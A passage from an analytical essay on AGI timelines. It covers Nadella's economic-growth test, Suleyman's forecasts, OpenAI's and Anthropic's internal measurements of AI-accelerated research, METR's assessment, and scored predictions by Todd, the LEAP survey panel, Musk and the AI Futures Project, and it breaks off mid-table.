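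He reasoned that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce similar growth. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in just over seven years, while one growing at 2% takes 35. His threshold is loose, because in the same answer he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries. At 5%, an economy doubles in about 14 years.

Government statisticians measure growth, so no AI company can declare that it has passed this test. This is the test's main advantage over every definition of AGI that OpenAI's leaders have used. Its main disadvantage is that it would detect AGI late, because a model could match people at every cognitive task years before enough companies had changed to move world growth to 10%. Nadella told Patel that putting AI to work would be a real challenge because companies have to change how they operate. He recalled that before personal computers,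 a multinational made a forecast by sending faxes round, and someone copied the figures into a memo that others then filled in. The spreadsheet was useful only once companies had reorganised that work.

Nadella's test therefore measures the last stage in the RAND report, when AI measurably changes the economy. Someone who used it would expect AGI later than Amodei does, even if they agreed with him about what every model can do. AI might also never meet the test if governments restricted it or voters rejected it. Nadella said that a democracy can't be stable if capital earns a return and labour doesn't, and he expected this to limit how widely companies could deploy AI.

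Patel pressed Nadella on whether he believed in such growth. Adding 10% to a world economy of about $100 trillion would create $10 trillion of new output every year. If that was possible within a few years, Patel asked, why was Microsoft spending $80 billion on computing and not $800 billion? Nadella answered that supply has to match demand and that a company needs proof that its past investment is earning money. When Patel pointed out that railway companies had built ahead of demand in the Industrial Revolution, Nadella replied that a lot of people had lost money. He expected the industry to overbuild, and looked forward to leasing other companies' data centres in 2027 and 2028 as prices fell.

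Those plans are better evidence of his expectations than the 10% figure. A chief executive who thought AGI likely by 2027 would expect a shortage of computing power that year, since every copy of the new system would need some, but Nadella was planning for a surplus. He could have been wrong about demand and still right about AGI, but in early 2025 he was clearly not investing Microsoft's money on the assumption that Amodei's date was right.

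### Whether work can run out

At the end of the interview, Patel asked Nadella whether a system would ever automate all cognitive labour. Nadella objected to the definition, saying that cognitive labour changes as tools improve. An AI agent might sort his email, and he would then review the three drafts that needed him. Patel asked whether AI would take over that second task as well. "It may," Nadella said, but then "there will be a third thing".

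In Nadella's view, a company could never finish automating "most economically valuable work", because people would move to new work that the market would value instead. The history of technology supports him so far, but his argument assumes that people will be better than AI at each new task. Patel gave the example of horses, which are still useful on some terrain but which nobody employs by the million any more. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of cognitive labour for only about 200 years and can do many other things. That is a reason to think human life would keep its purpose, but it doesn't show that people would do the new work, since a system that met Hassabis's definition of AGI could learn it as quickly as a person could.

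*Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the interview that Nadella did not expect AGI any time soon. His spending plans make that a fair inference, but the title overstates what he said, since he allowed that AI might become able to do the tasks Patel asked about. The post also notes that in a later interview he doubted OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in revenue in 2027, which is more specific than anything he said about when AGI would arrive.

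### From "benchmark hacking" to "AGI-pilled"

Nadella kept criticizing the industry for being self-absorbed. In May 2025, Windows Central reported, he said that technology had become a place where "we were celebrating ourselves and I just hate it", and that what mattered was who used a model and whether anything changed. Later that year he argued that the profits from AI would go to the platform, not to the company with the best model, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"*. Microsoft sells such a platform. *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed* (Endicott, 2026) reports that in September 2026, the month of OpenAI's announcement, he called the industry "way too self-obsessed" and said that ordinary people want to see the benefits of AI.

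Two months later Nadella described himself as "AGI-pilled", slang for won over by the prospect of AGI. According to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which quotes the original report in The Verge at length, he said he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" people must ask how to organise an economy around AGI. He worried that one model might learn from everything it sees until it could replace the knowledge inside every other company. It could then be a healthcare company or a bank, or even take over the government. If only one firm was left, he said, "then it's over, right? For all of us."

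This is a change from February 2025, though not about timing. He told Patel then that he did not see AI models as a winner-take-all market, because corporate customers insist on several suppliers and open-source models would keep the closed ones in check. By November 2026 he was taking the opposite outcome seriously, though he spoke conditionally and did not predict it. He also had a commercial reason to raise it, since the conversation had begun with a question about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's.

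On 6 December Nadella published an essay on LinkedIn, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". The first frontier is building intelligence and the second is building with it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*. Nadella welcomed the debate about pacing AI development, which he said had arisen because nobody understands well enough how to scale models while keeping them safe. In October he had admitted that he was wrong to think scaling models would also align them, meaning make them reliably do what people intend. Most of the essay is about the second frontier, where a company should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth".

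He took the idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return. In an invented example, a cheap model processes an invoice for one cent and gets 98% right, while a better one costs ten cents and gets 99% right. If a mistake costs $5 to fix, the better model saves five cents an invoice in mistakes but costs nine cents more, so the cheap one is the better choice. If a mistake costs $50, the better model saves 50 cents an invoice and is worth the price. Nadella thinks today's models are capable enough for much everyday office work, and for that work it would make little difference whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2037.

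Hunt (2026), in *Nadella says businesses are asking the wrong question about AI*, found the argument strong but convenient for Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot. The argument also suits Microsoft because the company's own models are not the most advanced.

Nadella gave no date for AGI in any of these statements, and his growth test has no deadline. The head of Microsoft's AI division has given a forecast.

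### Suleyman's dates

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI. In late 2024 he said on a podcast from The Verge that AGI might be up to ten years away. In 2026 he gave much nearer dates for narrower achievements.

| When he spoke | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Reach AGI | Within up to ten years, or by about the end of 2034 |
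| February 2026 | Fully automate most tasks that people do at a computer | February to August 2027 |
| June 2026 | Automate mundane tasks, but not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months | No takeover of jobs before about December 2027 |
| December 2026 | Exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks | "Likely" in 2027, "certainly" by 2028 |

Suleyman made his boldest forecast to the *Financial Times* in February. He expected full automation within 12 to 18 months and named accounting, legal work, marketing and project management, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. In June he said that AI would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, treated this as a reversal. The two statements are compatible, because a company can automate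 most of a job's tasks and still employ someone to do the rest. But he had narrowed his claim, because "mundane tasks" is a much smaller category than most of what people do at a computer.

On 7 December, at a Fortune conference, he gave a later date for a different achievement. Lichtenberg called the new timeline "slightly roomier" than February's. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, the latest date is 16 months later, December 2028 instead of August 2027. The new achievement is also easier in one important respect, because it doesn't require companies to trust a system enough to take people out of the process, as full automation does. A model can exceed human performance in a test while every company still has an employee check its output.

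Unlike most forecasts by company leaders, Suleyman's includes the word "certainly", which leaves no room for error. He will have been wrong if models do not outperform people on many digital knowledge tasks by the end of 2028. The word "many" makes this harder to show, because models already outperform most people on a good number of such tasks, and a critic would have to read "many" as "most".

Suleyman supported the forecast with the growth of computing power, saying that training runs using 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". Under the scaling law that Amodei and his colleagues published in 2020, a thousandfold increase would cut a model's error in predicting text by about 29%. Suleyman expected "incredible planners" and decision-makers with great judgement and taste, which goes well beyond what the law predicts.

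Even if he is right, Microsoft would not have AGI in the charter's sense, because digital knowledge work excludes nursing, building and most other physical work. Such digital work also doesn't require the original science in Hassabis's definition. His forecast of 2027 or 2028 therefore doesn't contradict or replace his earlier forecast of ten years.

He also said that Microsoft deliberately stayed two or perhaps three months behind the most advanced models because being at the front costs so much. A company that had failed to catch up would have reason to say the same. If the choice was deliberate, it suggests that Microsoft's leaders either didn't expect Amodei's feedback loop to close soon or expected to buy the results from whoever was ahead, since the loop could quickly widen a gap of a few months. Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, which would give it access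 to the results if OpenAI were ahead.

### Date, definition or declaration

Microsoft's leaders seem to differ on when AGI will arrive. Suleyman expects AI to outperform people at much office work within about two years, and his forecast for that part of AGI is close to those of Amodei and Hassabis. Nadella's investment plans in 2025 suggest that he expected AGI to take longer, but he has never named a year.

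Nadella also doubts the definition of AGI itself, because he thinks "all cognitive labour" keeps changing, and he would rather measure growth. Suleyman avoids this problem by forecasting performance on a class of tasks. OpenAI's leaders have expressed similar doubts about the term, and The Decoder pointed out in 2025 that Altman and Nadella were dismissing AGI while their companies' contracts depended on it.

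Nadella objects most firmly to AI companies declaring AGI themselves. For years this position also suited Microsoft, which would have lost rights and money if OpenAI's board had made such a declaration. The April 2026 contract revision offers a rough test of his motive, because he no longer had to object to protect Microsoft's revenue share. He still called the industry self-obsessed afterwards, in the same month that Brockman announced the AGI era, which suggests that the contract was not his only reason. But he also had other reasons to play down the frontier companies' achievements, since Microsoft competes with them for the same office customers.

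## What company measurements of AI-run research show

Amodei's dates for AGI depend on how fast research goes at the companies building AI. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can see how well AI does that research, while outsiders mostly can't. If the leaders have a good private reason to expect AGI soon, it is probably this evidence. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their internal measurements, and Anthropic let an outside group inspect many more.

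### How a success rate becomes a speed-up

In Amodei's feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI. The size of the speed-up depends largely on the work AI doesn't do.

Suppose that a research project takes 100 hours. The researcher could hand 60 hours of it to AI agents. The other 40 go on things that agents can't speed up, such as choosing the question and waiting for a model to train. Giving instructions and checking the result takes her a tenth of the time that doing a task herself would, and when an agent fails she does the task herself. If agents succeed at a fraction *q* of the work, the project takes

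40 + 60 × (0.1 + 1 − *q*) hours

| Agents' success rate | Time for the project | Speed compared with no agents |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 92 hours | 1.08 times |
| 46% | 78 hours | 1.28 times |
| 79% | 59 hours | 1.71 times |
| 100% | 46 hours | 2.17 times |

The hours are invented, but they show why a success rate can rise much faster than the pace of research. Doubling the rate from 23% to 46% makes the researcher only 18% faster, and even with perfect agents, she would still have to spend the 40 hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company ran into this limit once its model Claude was writing most of its code, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

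The same limit slows progress when each model helps develop the next. If a company needed 12 months to develop each model, and each new model made research 1.3 times as fast as before, five models would take 38 months instead of 60. But if six months of each model's development went to training runs that AI can't shorten, the five models would take 49 months, halving the time saved.

### OpenAI's success rates

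OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how the company evaluates coding agents on the tasks its researchers give them in their ordinary work, rather than on a set test. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed.

OpenAI published new results on 18 November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs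 for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

This unevenness makes the overall rise harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. At those success rates, agents given one monitoring task for every four pieces of serving code would complete 36% of the total. If they were given equal numbers of each, they would complete 52%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

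Better agents probably explain much of the rise, though. Rates rose in both time bands, even though researchers usually give harder work to an assistant they have learned to trust, which would push the rate down. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found fast improvement when they tested models that anyone can buy.

The way success was judged is less reassuring, because in September OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If agents clearly succeed at 30 tasks in 100, clearly fail at 30 and leave 40 in doubt, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The classifier may also miss the same errors as the agents and accept work that a careful researcher would reject.

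OpenAI measured activity too. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, although switching to more expensive models can raise that figure without more work getting done. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), but this total includes time spent on bad ideas.

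In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If that trade left the team exactly as productive, each remaining person with agents would do the work of about 1.7 people without them. The question was hypothetical, so the answers give only a rough idea of how much respondents value the agents.

Researchers also told OpenAI that agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents keep contributing such insights, the 40 hours in the example would start to shrink as well.

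### A 2028 goal in the AGI era

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it said in its September report that it had reached this goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI published this definition and declared success in the same report, relying on its own measurements. A month later, its agents still failed or needed help on 65% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They presumably needed help at least as often on tasks lasting days. The definition allows for this, since interns work under direction, but that allowance makes the milestone less impressive than it sounds.

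OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can advance AI and its safety under human supervision. OpenAI restated this goal three days after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. If Astra already matched people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it could do an AI researcher's job, and OpenAI would not need another 18 months to build a system that can.

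Brockman could answer that the company's charter only requires AGI to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, and that AI research may be one of the exceptions. That would be consistent, though awkward for a company that expects AI research to produce the other advances. It would also mean that the internal system Altman expected to call AGI by the end of 2026 could arrive 15 months before one that can do his own researchers' work. Hassabis could not give this answer, because his definition has no exceptions. In its November report, OpenAI still described people as "central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

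The 2028 date is a target with no stated probability. A straight line through the March and October success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks reaches 100% around the end of February 2028, just in time to meet the target. But success rates rarely rise in a straight line to 100%, and a system that could do every half-day task would still not be a researcher. Errors can build up over a long project, as LeCun described. Agents catch many of them by running tests, but those tests don't reveal that an agent has spent weeks on the wrong question.

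Even so, some outsiders expect this capability before OpenAI's target date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published a wider range of measurements, in its June report and in September's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August it also gave an estimate of how much AI speeds up its research overall. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that estimate with a private version of the document containing it.

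| What Anthropic measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to its codebase that Claude wrote | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times as much |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | March 2026 | 4 times as much |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | August 2026 | 26% |
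| Overall pace of research, compared with having no AI | August 2026 | Just under 2 times as fast |

The multiples are smaller for measures that track progress more closely. Lines of code track it least closely, because an agent may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and engineers now ask for small tools they would never have written by hand. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

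The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 research staff, and people are bad at this kind of estimate. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. The trial shows how wrong such estimates can be, but not that AI slows down Anthropic's staff, because the programmers were using much weaker models. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic itself thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

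By Anthropic's measure, Claude leads 26% of research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights each task by the time people would spend on it, and counts Claude as leading if it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. Claude provides some of the ratings itself. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is the success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate.

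Anthropic has also run controlled tests, which avoid the problem of a changing mix of tasks. In one, the company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the test sets the goal and the way to check it in advance, and AI is strongest at this kind of work.

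Another test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. These results don't show that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the researchers had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when they had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

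Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In April it reported that a group of Claude agents had worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

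### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has been less specific. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the company from Hassabis in August, said in November that AI agents control part of its computing power and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how large that part is, and that Kavukcuoglu said full recursive self-improvement was still far away. Yet he also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He appears to mean what Hassabis calls "soft self-improvement", in which agents help scientists build the next model.

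Google's best-known numbers date from June 2025, when Pichai told Lex Fridman that about 30% of the company's code used suggestions from AI but estimated that its engineers had become only about 10% faster. Agents have improved greatly since then. Hassabis's move in October 2026 to a forecast of two to three years may reflect what he has seen them do, but he has published nothing that would let outsiders check.

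### What an outside group saw

The best evidence on whether companies' private data supports early dates for AGI comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

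METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

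METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% figure is a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to its public one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was also just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.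 On both points METR saw slightly more acceleration than Anthropic had acknowledged, which counts against the suspicion that the company exaggerates it.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Amodei has information that outsiders lack, but people who have seen much of it still disagree about what it means.

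Companies have begun to release other private data. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both men want to use such data to decide when companies should slow down. Pretraining loss is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because it doesn't capture the effects of the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

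The speed of research alone also isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who thought AGI was ten years away at the old pace would expect it in five years if progress stayed twice as fast. She would expect it in just under eight years if the true speedup was 1.3 times, and in just over three if it was 3 times. METR said neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it. A forecaster who thought AGI was 40 years away at the old pace would still expect to wait 20 years at double the speed. She could conclude from Amodei's figures that the loop has started, but to accept his date she would also have to agree with him about how much work is left, which no company has measured.

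## Scored predictions and surveys of executives and outsiders

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but company leaders, academics and professional forecasters have made shorter-range predictions about AI, many of which can now be checked. The results give some idea of who has best judged the recent pace of progress and whose longer forecasts might deserve more trust.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

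Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October. He took many of them from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he had joined in August 2025. The institute surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events. Todd also looked at his own published predictions, a survey of AI researchers, and the scenario of very fast progress in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

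He compared each forecast with the result and, for his own formal forecasts, checked whether the result fell within the range he had given. Three of the five results did, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he had expected.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
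| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

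Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He suggests assuming that whatever they expect in six months will take between six and 18 months.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most, yet models passed it about a year early. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also underrated how quickly low scores can grow. If a model scores 2% on a test and its score doubles every six months, it will score 32% after two years. A forecaster who saw the score rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points every six months would have predicted 10%.

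AI researchers missed by much more in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

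Most of the more cautious forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026. Todd agreed with them, but his forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Someone who judges AGI by Nadella's growth test therefore has less reason to discount the cautious forecasters than someone who judges it by what models can do.

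The comparison is also a little unfair to the panel. Its members had to give numerical answers to questions the institute chose, while company leaders mostly chose what to predict and how to word it. If an executive says something "could" happen within a year, people may credit him with foresight if it does and forget the remark if it doesn't.

### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei made one of the few predictions by an AI company leader that included both a number and a deadline. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, he said that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in 12 months it might be writing essentially all of it. The first deadline was 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the second was March 2026.

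AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the 90% prediction as missed, but Amodei had said in October 2025 that it had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies Anthropic worked with.

Amodei had not said whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was clearly wrong, since Google, one of the largest software companies, had reported three months before the deadline that about 30% of its code used AI suggestions. If he meant Anthropic's code, the answer depends on how one counts. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. That could mean 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so if it had passed 90% eight months earlier.

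Alternatively, Amodei may have been counting code that never reached the codebase. Suppose Claude writes 9,000 lines for a project and engineers write 1,000. The engineers keep all their own lines but throw away 6,000 of Claude's, most of them from quick experiments. Claude wrote 90% of the lines but only 75% of those kept. Both figures are accurate, but someone who wants the prediction to have come true has a reason to cite the first.

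The judges also differ over how much lateness matters. AI Forecast Ledger marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true eight months late scores the same as one that never does. Todd gives credit for coming close. By his rule, a forecast of six months made in March 2025 should have come true by September 2026, and Anthropic was at least near 90% by then. This difference helps explain why AI Forecast Ledger counted only one hit among its first five settled predictions while Todd found the leaders only slightly too optimistic. The site also aims to grade the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, and not all of them came from company leaders.

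Todd's rule would change AGI dates considerably if it held over longer periods. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, about two years later. Multiplying that wait by one to three gives a date between March 2027 and March 2031. But Todd based the rule on predictions about the next few months, and the error could be much larger or smaller over two years. Another test will come in January 2027, because Amodei forecast in January 2026 that models might do most of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months.

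### Musk's dates

Elon Musk has given dates for AGI, or for something beyond it, for longer than most of his rivals.

| When he spoke | What AI would be | By when |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Vastly smarter than humans | Within five years, or by July 2025 |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029; he would be "surprised" if it took longer |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | Probably around the end of 2025 |
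| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 |

Two of these deadlines have passed. AI Forecast Ledger lists the end-of-2025 prediction as missed, and the 2020 prediction also failed. By late 2025 AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, but it still made mistakes that few adults would make.

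It is hard to find a reading of Musk's claim on which it first became true in 2025, though his defenders can say that "smarter" has no agreed test. If he meant smarter than any human at something, AI had met that standard long before, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. If he meant everything, his standard was at least as demanding as Hassabis's. More generously, he might have meant a broad average of mental tasks, but nobody has agreed on which tasks to include or how to weight them.

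His expected wait has barely changed. In April 2024 he thought AI would overtake any individual in about 21 months. In January 2026, 21 months later, he thought it would take another 11 to 23 months. Shane Legg, by contrast, has kept the same date, so his expected wait has shrunk. A forecaster who always says "in a year or two" may eventually be right, but his forecasts don't help anyone judge when to expect it.

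Musk's 2029 forecast has held up better than his failed deadlines, though it is still unresolved. Many people would have called it extreme in 2022, but it now falls at the late end of the range Hassabis gave in October 2026.

### What the expert panel expects

Large surveys ask people the same question at the same time, so they avoid some of the problems with comparing remarks from interviews. But the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 2047, was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same question differently could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2023 survey is now mainly useful as a record of what researchers believed before the progress of the past three years.

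LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute published the main results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey's experts include computer scientists, people who work in the industry, economists and policy researchers.

The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms at least 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

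| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest such task AI would complete by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The experts' estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% in the year by which 62.5% of the arrivals before 2100 have happened, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Interpolating between the experts' 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 puts that year at about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is nearly 30 years later than Hassabis's range.

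The definition accounts for some of that gap. A system could outperform people at most paid work, as OpenAI's charter requires, and still fail LEAP's test because it was poor at one office job. The panel's question also adds a delay, since AGI has to go on sale at an affordable price before most of the panel can agree that it exists. In other ways the test is easier than Hassabis's, because it leaves out physical work and the system has to beat a very good professional, not Einstein. Differences like these seem unlikely to explain a three-decade gap by themselves.

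The question about software tasks is easier to check. It uses METR's time horizon, here the length of the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon of any measured model was an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes nearly matched what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year.

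Going from that figure to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two forecasters estimate doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. At those rates, the time horizon would reach eight hours by about October 2026. Even if it doubled only every eight months, it would pass eight hours in the spring of 2027. In either case, the superforecasters' median of 2028 and the experts' median of 2030 would both be too late.

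The institute has also asked twice how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, farming at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 superforecasters and experts who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The public's average rose by only 0.07. Superforecasters, who in Todd's account had been among the furthest behind, raised their estimates the most.

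These results pool industry staff with academics and other experts. The combined group expects AGI much later than the AI companies' leaders do, but the results can't show whether people who work at those companies expect it sooner than professors do.

### Independents who expect it sooner

Some independent forecasters give dates as early as the company leaders' or earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a superhuman AI researcher, arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

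All the authors think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Their estimates of the chance that the second arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The 65% estimate puts the median date before the end of 2027. That is over a year earlier than Amodei's median for powerful AI, which is about early 2029, and at least ten months before Hassabis's range begins. The second milestone is also at least as demanding as Amodei's powerful AI.

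Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI alone was making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in even the fastest version of their own model. They then tried several ways to work out what the assessment implied.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
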